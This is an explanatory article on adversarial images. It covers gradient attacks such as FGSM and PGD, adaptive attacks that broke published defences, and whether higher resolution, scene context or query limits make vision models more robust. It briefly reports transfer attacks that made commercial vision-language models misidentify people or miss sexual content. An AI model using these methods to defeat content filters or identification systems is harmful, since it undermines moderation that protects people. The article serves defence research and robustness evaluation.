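# Higher resolution, scene context and limited query access as defences against adversarial images

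## What an adversarial image is and how a defence against it is tested

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer vision model gets it wrong but a person would not. The alteration is often too faint to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a small, carefully chosen change to a test image could push a neural network towards almost any answer. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, includes two common examples, a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon and a stop sign that a model no longer recognises once a few black and white stickers are on it.

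Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, share this weakness with earlier, small image classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images with techniques about a decade old, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 answered as though the images showed something else. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

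Nobody has a full defence against adversarial images. Three partial ones are to give the model higher-resolution images, to give it information about the scene, and to limit how often an attacker can query it. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of these helps, and such experiments are easy to get wrong. Over the years, many defences have looked strong only because their designers tested them against weak attacks.

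### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for every pixel (red, green and blue), so the input dimension, n, is width × height × 3. The 32 × 32 images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have n = 3,072, and a 224 × 224 photograph has n = 150,528.

The list passes through a series of layers. In the simple networks described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the label is cat.

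Each possible image is a point in a space with n axes. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the border where two labels tie for the highest score. An adversarial example is a point on the wrong side of the border but very close to an ordinary image. Ordinary training puts most ordinary images on the right side but does nothing in particular to keep the border away from them. For this reason, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that the existence of adversarial examples should not be surprising.

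### Following the gradient

An engineer trains a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each of the image's n numbers, the direction of change that raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

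The cheapest attack takes a single step. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any one pixel value may change. For example, a grey image might have four pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a budget of 8. If the gradient is positive for the first, third and fourth pixels and negative for the second, the attack changes the values to 108, 112, 148 and 168. Each pixel moves by the whole budget in the direction that should increase the loss.

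A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point being a good guide all the way out to the edge of the budget, and often it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾)), x − ε, x + ε )

The step size is α, and the clip moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit. With α = 2, the first pixel in the example goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. If the gradient still points upwards, a fifth step would take it to 110, and the clip returns it to 108. If the gradient for another pixel changes sign halfway through, the remaining steps can move that pixel in the opposite direction, which the one-step attack cannot do.

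PGD became the standard attack largely through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several images, and the final loss was nearly the same every time. From this they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that rare perturbations with much higher loss might exist that PGD does not find.

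### Measuring the size of a change

A budget means little without a way of measuring the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Mean squared error (MSE) is the sum of the squared changes divided by n. For the four-pixel image:

| Change to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, +8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
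| +16, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| +8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The perturbations in the top two rows have the same L2 and MSE, but only the top one fits an L∞ budget of 8. Most papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes a budget of 8 equal to 8/255, or about 0.031.

Comparisons between resolutions depend heavily on how the change to the image is measured. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the relation MSE = (L2)²/n, where n is the number of values in the image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an MSE of about 0.001 at any image size, but the L2 norm is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 12 for a 224 × 224 photograph. An experimenter who holds L2 fixed while raising the resolution therefore allows the attacker a smaller change per pixel, so a reader has to check which measure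 was held constant before concluding that more pixels helped or hurt.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms measures what people notice, but use them because the rest of the field does. They also show that a very small change can be enough to fool a classifier. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they made a well-known classifier misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of one step out of 255.

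### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempted images on which the attack achieves its aim. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack at all. If the attacker only wants an error, and attempts only the images that the model got right to begin with, then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

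Mądry and colleagues' best-known CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8. So the attack succeeded on about 48% of the images that the network had classified correctly without it.

The formula also shows that a defence can reduce both attack success and robust accuracy. Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 50% to 45% but lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 80%. Robust accuracy then falls from 47.5% to 44%. The defender can truthfully report that attacks succeed less often, even though the model now makes more mistakes both with and without an attacker.

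### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The network in that example owed its resistance to adversarial training, the defence researchers usually compare all others against. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the model's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. This is a min-max problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimise the average loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget. The model has to put a whole small box around each image on the right side of the boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary and a larger network than classifying the image alone. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained this way sometimes output the same class for every image.

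Results have improved slowly since 2017. The main leaderboard is *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks. Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models on it in *VanillaBench*. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, at half that budget, the 30 listed models average 46.69% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy averages 8.5 percentage points below that of the same architectures trained normally. Alex Robey, who works on these defences at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that progress had flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years.

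Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A model trained against L∞ attacks gets only limited protection from other kinds of change, and Mądry and colleagues found that training against large one-step attacks gave no robustness to PGD.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defender to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows.

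Attacks are mainly divided by goal into untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer, and targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer. Targeted success is harder to achieve and usually more alarming. When a classifier has 1,000 classes, some of them dog breeds, an untargeted attack may succeed just by getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable, and a defence that stops targeted attacks may still let many untargeted ones through.

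Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute exact gradients, so PGD applies directly. A query attacker has no weights but can send inputs and learn from the answers, in effect estimating the gradient by trial. A transfer attacker builds the image on a surrogate model that the attacker owns, hoping the image also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples carry over between networks, even those trained on different data. Zhang and colleagues relied on this to attack commercial systems without their weights, running plain PGD on public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

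In Mądry and colleagues' tests, attacks did more damage when the attacker had more access to the network. Seven steps of white-box PGD cut the accuracy of their hardened CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0%. Images built by the same method on a separately trained copy cut it to 64.2%, and images built on a copy with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0%. A defender who ran only the last test would have concluded that the problem was more or less solved.

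### Why the attacker must know about the defence

In 2015 one defence looked like a solution. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, which softens the probabilities. They then trained a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those soft probabilities, and set T back to 1 for use. The success rate of a leading attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the method also worked against the fast gradient sign attack.

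*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why. A network trained with its logits divided by T = 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 they are no longer divided. Scaling up the cat, dog and fox logits from earlier to 200, 100 and 0 gives "dog" a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Changing a pixel slightly has almost no effect on such a small probability, so the gradient is close to zero and an attack that follows it fails. An attack that works on the logits directly also fails, because it gives equal weight to large changes in logits that no longer affect the outcome. But the decision boundary was still as close to the images as before. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, made two other small changes, and got their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images while altering 4.7%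 of the pixels on average. The same attack on an undefended network succeeded 86% of the time.

An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Distillation was not an isolated case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient. Adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the other two, and its claims held up.

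A defence's own results sometimes show that the attack used to test it was too weak. One of the seven defences converted each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, a step with no useful gradient, and also used adversarial training. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack but 67% against images transferred from another model. A good white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a transfer attack, because an attacker with the weights can do everything a transfer attacker can. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the conversion to compute gradients, accuracy dropped to 30%, worse than with adversarial training alone.

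Carlini and colleagues apply an old rule from cryptography, that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. A threat model can still legitimately include hidden model weights or a cap on queries. The attacker in the test must then know about the cap and be free to use all, some or none of the permitted queries, in whatever way works best.

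## The argument that resolution, context and limited access should help

A theoretical argument from 2023 supports all three measures. Its proponents ask why vision models are unstable, meaning that a tiny change to an image can change the model's answer. They conclude that no design can remove the instability, because it comes from the task of sorting images into categories. They say a defender can still reduce it by raising the resolution of images, telling the model about the context, labelling the training images exhaustively and preventing attackers from accessing the system frequently. They ran no attacks to test these claims, so the argument depends entirely on its reasoning, and one step of that reasoning fails.

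### Every classifier has unstable images

Suppose someone blends a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, 1% at a time. The classifier labels the first image "cat" and the last "dog", so somewhere in between, two neighbouring blends get different labels. Smaller steps locate this change more precisely but don't remove it. An image exactly where the label changes is an unstable point, because arbitrarily small changes to it can alter its label.

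The general version relies on the space of images being connected, meaning that one can move gradually from any image to any other without leaving the space. If every image sat inside a small zone where the label stayed the same, the "cat" images and all the others would form two regions with no border between them, which is impossible in a connected space. Any classifier that uses at least two labels therefore has unstable points, whether it is a neural network or a person pressing buttons.

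The set of real image files is not quite connected, because pixel values come in steps of 1/255, but the boundary still runs between images one step apart. A model that outputs probabilities can avoid the jump by changing gradually from 51% cat to 49% cat. The jump returns when a system has to choose an action, such as whether to brake.

Adversarial images are a problem because the boundary between classes passes very close to ordinary photographs. A boundary is harmless where it crosses images with no right answer, such as an even blend of a cat and a dog. Connectedness doesn't imply anything about how close the boundary is to ordinary photographs. The argument for resolution is meant to address that distance.

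### Why more pixels should help

A cat is still a cat if it moves a few pixels to the left or tilts slightly. If a classifier treats shifted and rotated versions of an image alike, each unstable image has unstable shifted and rotated copies. A finer grid has more positions to shift to, so the number of copies grows on the order of n² for an image n pixels wide and n pixels high. This effect alone suggests that higher resolution would make the classifier more vulnerable.

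The next step is about volume. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a cube with n axes and a volume of 1. The images within an L2 distance ε of an unstable point form a ball, whose volume for even n is

V = π^(n/2) · εⁿ / (n/2)!

For any fixed ε, the factorial eventually outgrows the numerator. The table gives the volume of the largest ball that fits inside the cube (ε = 0.5) and an upper limit on the share of the cube that n² such balls could cover.

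| n | One ball | n² balls, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 0.001% |

For a 32 × 32 colour image, with n = 3,072, even a ball of radius 1 fills only about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁶ of the cube, and nine million such balls still fill a negligible fraction. Switching to the L∞ norm doesn't help the attacker either, because the images within 8/255 of a point fill a box of volume at most 0.063ⁿ, which is also negligible.

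So an image picked at random almost never lies near the unstable point or any of its copies, and the chance falls as n rises. The proponents conclude that higher resolution should make a model more stable.

### The case for context, labels and limited access

The argument for context is that a photograph leaves out information that would help identify an object. Photographers tend to centre an object and fill the frame with it, so a model cannot infer its true size. The image may also omit where the object is, what surrounds it and what it is made of. An ear and a wing can look much the same in pixels, though nobody would confuse them in life. René Magritte illustrated the difference between an object and its picture by painting a pipe above a caption denying that it was a pipe. A camera pointed at a printed picture of a traffic light receives much the same pixels as one pointed at a real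 traffic light, and those pixels alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Extra information is supposed to help in two ways. It raises n, the number of values in the input, and it removes symmetries. For example, a stop sign can appear anywhere in a picture but stands only in certain places along a road. The benefit of raising n depends on the volume argument being right. Context may also help for a reason unrelated to geometry, which is that an attacker who controls the pixels may not control the map, the clock or a second sensor.

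Proponents of limiting access argue that even if unstable points always exist, an attacker still has to find one. An attacker who relies on queries has to search by trial and error, so limiting how often each user can call the model slows the search. The proponents leave out attacks that need no access to the target.

Their fourth measure, exhaustive labelling, is meant to fix training sets that give each photograph one label however many objects it contains. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 33.3% of the images needed more than one label. They gave up on labelling every visible object because some covered only a few dozen pixels and the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. Better labels may still help somewhat. *A law of adversarial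 risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that random label errors guarantee vulnerability in models that fit their training data perfectly, given enough data, though naturally occurring errors did less damage in its experiments. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and reported that networks trained on the full spread of answers resisted attacks better. Those labels recorded people's uncertainty about one object rather than listing every object present. Models that list several objects can also be attacked. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, attacked two such models and in some cases made them report every label in the dataset at once. Learning which objects tend to occur together can even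 make models more vulnerable, according to *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (2021), because an attack on one label then carries over to others.

### A boundary is more than copies of one point

The volume argument limits only how many images lie near one unstable point and its shifted or rotated copies. But the boundary is a surface with infinitely many unstable points, most of which are not copies of each other. As n grows, the volume of each ball around a point on the surface shrinks rapidly, but the number of balls needed to cover the surface can grow just as rapidly. The argument does not rule this out, and it happens with a very simple classifier.

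This classifier averages the numbers in an image and labels it "light" if the average is above one half and "dark" otherwise. Its boundary is the plane through the middle of the cube where the average is exactly one half. It has the symmetries, because shifting an image with wraparound or turning it by 90 degrees doesn't change the average. If the volume argument were sound, a random image would almost never lie near this plane.

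Let every value in the image be random and uniform between 0 and 1. Each has a variance of 1/12, so the average of n of them has a standard deviation of 1/√(12n). The shortest way to the plane is to change every value by the same amount, namely the gap between the average and one half. The L2 norm of that change is √n times the gap. Its standard deviation is therefore

√n × 1/√(12n) = 1/√12 ≈ 0.29

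and n has dropped out. About two thirds of random images lie within 0.29 of the boundary at any resolution. In the table, "typical" means one standard deviation for the distance to the boundary, and the root-mean-square distance for pairs of images.

| Colour image | n | Typical L2 distance to the boundary | Typical change to each value | Typical L2 distance between two random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
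| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.29 | 1.3/255 | 23 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.29 | 0.2/255 | 158 |

At 32 × 32, an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can flip the label of all but a few random images in a billion. At 224 × 224, the typical change needed per value is smaller than the smallest step an ordinary image file allows, so the attacker can raise or lower about 29,000 of the 150,528 values by one step and leave the rest alone. The extra resolution doesn't help the defender if the change is measured by L2, and it makes the change needed about seven times smaller if measured by L∞.

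The brightness rule is a silly classifier, but a surprisingly robust one. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) first proved a limit on the robustness of every possible classifier. They used a form of concentration of measure, the tendency of points in a high-dimensional space to crowd near the edge of any large region. By their formula, if a class holds no more than half of all possible images, an attacker can change the label of at least 99% of the images in it by altering about 90 of the 3,072 values at 32 × 32, or about 630 of the 150,528 at 224 × 224. The share of the image that has to change falls from 3% to 0.4%. They then proved that the brightness rule comes within a constant factor of this limit. They also showed that when pixel values are very finely graded, an L2 change of about 3.3 is enough for 99% of the images in such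 a class, however many pixels there are.

Some of these changes would not count as adversarial, because a person would notice them too. Dai and Gifford's illustration is a line drawing of a parachute laid over random static. The drawing alters only a small share of the image's values, but a person would see the parachute.

The counterexample and the argument it refutes share a weakness, because both concern images picked at random from the whole cube, which look like television static rather than photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes of images occupy a tiny part of the cube, and that this part shrinks as resolution rises. The average of a random image drifts towards one half as it gains pixels, but a photograph with an average of 0.4 keeps it at any reasonable resolution. Someone attacking the brightness rule therefore has to raise that photograph's average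 by 0.1 whether n is 3,072 or 150,528. The counterexample shows that rare instability does not follow from shrinking balls, but only experiments on photographs can settle whether real networks get better or worse with more pixels.

### What symmetry does to the boundary

The proponents also argue that symmetry causes instability, so context should help by removing symmetries. The evidence on this point is better, though mixed.

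A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved that such a classifier can give every wraparound shift of an image the same label only if it classifies by average brightness.

They then trained networks to tell apart just two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. An L2 change of about 1 was needed to make a fully connected network, which has no built-in shift invariance, confuse the two images. A shift-invariant convolutional network needed a change of only about 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, or roughly 0.04 for a 28 × 28 image, so it failed more easily on larger images. This differs somewhat from raising the resolution of a photograph, because the dot stays one pixel wide while the background grows, whereas an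 object in a sharper photograph gains pixels in proportion to its background.

The effect also appeared on ordinary test sets. Singla and colleagues compared versions of one network design on handwritten digits, ranging from one that gave a digit the same label after a shift 18% of the time to one that did so 98% of the time. The more consistent versions were less robust. Among well-known ImageNet networks, the least consistent convolutional one, AlexNet, was the most robust to attack. AlexNet differs from the others in many other ways, so the digit experiment is better evidence that consistency under shifts reduces robustness.

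Yet *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports the opposite for other symmetries: networks with rotation and scale symmetry built into their layers withstood attacks better than standard convolutional networks, without adversarial training. One of Singla and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggests how both results could be true. When the two classes consisted of random patterns, the average L2 distance needed to fool the shift-invariant network was 0.033, against 0.113 for the fully connected one. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the shift-invariant network was the more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. Shifted copies of a wave are all mixtures of the same two basic waves, so they add no new directions to the data. Shifted copies of a random pattern do add new directions, and the classes spread out until they nearly touch. Symmetry seems to reduce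 robustness when it pushes the classes together, so removing a symmetry that doesn't do this may not help a defender.

### Rare points and points an attacker can find

Even a sound proof that unstable images are rare would be little guide to attacks, because attackers do not pick images at random. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest change that flips a label with the distance needed in a random direction. Where the decision boundary is fairly flat, the random distance is in theory about √d times the smallest change, where d is the input dimension, and their experiments on trained networks supported this. For ImageNet photographs the ratio was about 400. They changed a photograph's label from cauliflower to artichoke both ways, and only the random noise was plainly visible.

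The reason is easiest to see with the brightness rule. A step in a random direction raises some pixel values and lowers others, so the average hardly changes and the image moves almost parallel to the plane instead of towards it. An attacker who knows the rule raises every value, which moves the image directly towards the plane.

If the distance to the boundary stays the same, more pixels protect against accidents such as sensor noise, because the random noise needed to cross the boundary grows with √d. They protect far less against someone with even a little control. When Fawzi and colleagues also let an attacker search for the best change within a randomly chosen 1% of the available dimensions, the change needed was only about 10 times the minimum, which can still be hard to see.

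An attacker may need only one gradient step to find the right direction. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks with random weights and two labels. They proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step changes the label, and that the step's L2 norm is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of the image and d is the number of pixel values. This is the root-mean-square pixel value, so it stays about the same as the number of pixels increases, while the image's own norm grows. A random change of that size would almost always fail to change the label. The proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that do not widen much, and its constants may be large.

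Proponents of the 2023 argument reply that they never claimed unstable points could be eliminated, and that what matters in practice is whether anyone can find them. This is fair, but it makes the defence depend mostly on limited access rather than resolution. A white-box attacker doesn't need to search at random, so the rarity of unstable points is no obstacle. A cap on queries could make it slow or expensive for a query attacker to find the right direction, but no cap could have stopped Zhang and colleagues from building their transfer attacks on other models.

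## How the number of pixels changes what an attacker can do

An attacker who can compute gradients changes every value in an image at once, so each extra pixel gives the attacker more values to change. Whether this helps depends on how strongly the model responds to each value.

### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier with two labels picks one by the sign of a weighted sum of the image's values. If the attacker may change each value by up to ε, the best attack adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The score then moves by

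ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of the weights. With weights of 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 and a budget of 8, the score moves by 9.6.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that vulnerability should grow in proportion to n, which assumes that weights stay the same size as images grow. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the weights get smaller. Engineers start training with random weights whose variance is about 1/n, so that the score keeps the same typical size however many inputs there are. A typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, and the absolute values of n such weights add up to about √n.

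The table shows the effect for weights drawn from a bell curve with variance 1/n and an image whose root-mean-square value is 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Colour image | n | Typical score | Typical shift from random noise of ±8/255 | Shift from an attack with a budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.4 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 9.7 |

Random noise mostly cancels itself out at either size, and the attack doesn't.

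Some linear classifiers do not become more vulnerable as images grow. The brightness rule from the previous section gives every value a weight of 1/n, so its L1 norm is 1 and a budget of ε can shift the average by up to ε at any resolution. To avoid becoming more vulnerable, a classifier needs weights that shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the usual random starting weights shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

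### From one layer to a deep network

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value plays the role that a weight plays in a linear model. A small attack with an L∞ budget of ε raises the loss by about ε times the L1 norm of this gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that at the start of training this norm grows like √n, where n is the number of pixel values, in both fully connected and convolutional networks.

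The proof follows the paths from a pixel to an output, each of which contributes the product of the weights along it. Larger layers have more paths, but their starting weights are smaller, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expected squared gradient of an output with respect to one pixel value is therefore 1/n, whatever the network's depth or layout. The typical gradient is 1/√n in size, so the sizes of the n gradients again add up to about √n.

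The proof assumes that the weights are independent and average zero, that half the units are switched off at random, and that every pixel has the same pattern of paths to the output. These assumptions describe an untrained network well, but not a trained one. The proof also leaves out residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side, copying pixels to fill the space. They trained convolutional networks of the same size at each resolution and attacked them using PGD, with tiny perturbations of at most about 0.2/255. After ordinary training, the gradient norm on test images still grew like √n and the networks became more vulnerable, although clean accuracy was the same at every image size. Adversarial training weakened the growth, which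 had nearly disappeared by the point where stronger adversarial training began to reduce accuracy.

On the training images, the gradient norm stopped depending on resolution even without adversarial training. So the networks seem to have learned small gradients only near those images and kept roughly their initial gradients elsewhere.

A network's architecture can make it slightly more robust. In theory, a network that shrinks its image by averaging neighbouring values should have smaller gradients than one that skips values, and if it does all its shrinking this way, its gradients shouldn't depend on the number of pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks of each kind. The averaging networks were more robust at almost the same accuracy, but less robust than the theory predicted, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger than expected.

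### Copied pixels need not hurt

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, so a classifier should be able to ignore the enlargement. Suppose each pixel becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, which turns n numbers into b²n. A classifier for the larger image can average each block and run the original image's classifier on the averages.

If an attacker changes no pixel value in the enlarged image by more than ε, no block average changes by more than ε either. Any successful attack on the enlarged image therefore gives a successful attack on the original with the same L∞ budget. The reverse also holds, because the attacker can copy the change to each original pixel across its whole block, so the L∞ robustness is the same for both images.

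The L2 robustness improves. The cheapest way to move a block's average by m is to move all b² of its values by m, which has an L2 norm of

√(b² · m²) = b · m

compared with m for the single original pixel. This holds for every block, so the whole attack needs b times the L2 budget. For example, moving the average of a 2 × 2 block by 8 takes an L2 change of 16. Mean squared error stays the same, because the squared L2 norm and the number of values both grow by b².

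*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this construction to prove that if an L2 budget of ε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the original images with some probability, a budget of bε is enough to fool every possible classifier of the enlarged images with the same probability, and vice versa. Apart from this change of scale, copying pixels therefore makes it neither harder nor easier to classify the images robustly.

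That change of scale can reverse a conclusion about whether higher resolution helps. The table compares a 32 × 32 classifier that fails at a budget of 8/255 per value, or 1.74 in L2, with three possible 224 × 224 classifiers. It assumes that the attack changes every value by the same amount.

| Change per value that fools the 224 × 224 classifier | L2 norm of that change | Compared by L∞ | Compared by L2 |
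|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.17 | equally robust | 7 times more robust |
| 3/255 | 4.56 | 2.7 times less robust | 2.6 times more robust |
| 1.14/255 | 1.74 | 7 times less robust | equally robust |

A classifier that averages blocks is in the top row. A network with random weights behaves like the bottom row, because the L2 norm of its outputs' gradients doesn't depend on n. Someone testing the classifier in the middle row could accurately report either that higher resolution helped or that it hurt.

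The reason networks don't learn to average the copied pixels in each block is easy to see in a linear classifier. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of the training image. All the values in a block are equal, so all its weights change by the same amount, and any random differences they started with remain unless training also shrinks all the weights. These differences have no effect on clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies by different amounts. When a 32 × 32 image is enlarged to 224 × 224, each pixel becomes a block of 49 copies, and 48 of every 49 directions in the space of images are untrained in this way. Adversarial training can correct the weights because it includes images whose copies differ.

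Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with enlarged MNIST digits fit this explanation. After ordinary training, the networks for larger images were much easier to attack. After adversarial training, the L2 change needed to fool the network roughly doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and doubled again at 112 × 112, as it would for a classifier that averages blocks.

Real high-resolution photographs also contain fine detail that smaller copies lack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested these too, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256 × 256 pixels and at smaller sizes. After ordinary training, networks were again more vulnerable at higher resolutions. But adversarial training produced a better combination of accuracy and robustness at full size than at smaller sizes. The adversarially trained networks benefited from the extra detail, so the ordinary networks' greater vulnerability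 came from how they had learned to use it.

### When every classifier must fail

Shafahi and colleagues proved that no robust classifier exists when the images of each class are spread widely enough over the cube of possible images, so better training can't help in that case. Their proof relies on concentration of measure, the crowding of points near the edges of large regions, which Dai and Gifford also used.

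The idea starts from the isoperimetric inequality. Of all flat shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest edge, so it gains the least area when a thin margin is added around it. A similar result holds for points drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions. As *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, of all regions with the same probability, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest points within a given distance of it.

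Shafahi and colleagues extended this result to the cube. If a region fills half of the cube, the points within an L2 distance ε of it fill at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. That is at least 89% for ε = 0.5 and 99.4% for ε = 1, whatever the number of dimensions. By comparison, the cube's diagonal is 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 one.

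Now take a class whose label covers no more than half of the cube. The other labels cover at least half, so nearly every image is within a distance of 1 of some other label. An image drawn at random from the class is either misclassified already or open to an attack of L2 size ε with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This is the bound as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state it, with a misprint in the exponent corrected. U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and ε = 1 gives a probability of 99.3%. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) applies a similar argument to mistakes instead of class boundaries. If the test images are concentrated in this sense and a classifier gets a fixed share of them wrong, most of the rest lie near an image it gets wrong.

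The guarantee is much weaker for L∞ attacks. Suppose a classifier uses only one value in the image and chooses "light" if that value is above one half. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can flip the classifier's answer only when that value is within 8/255 of one half. This is true of roughly 6% of random images, and adding pixels doesn't change that percentage. The theorem has to hold even for a useless classifier like this one.

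The density U is a more serious problem because it can be extremely large. A class spread evenly over a share V of the cube has U = 1/V. If the images of a class use only half the range of each value, V is 2⁻ⁿ, and the bound stays below zero, where it guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 26 at 32 × 32 or 182 at 224 × 224. Two images picked at random from the cube are typically only 23 or 158 apart, so the theorem would guarantee a successful attack only if the attacker were allowed to change the image into an entirely different one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real classes are on average even smaller than in this example, so the bound guaranteed nothing at realistic attack sizes.

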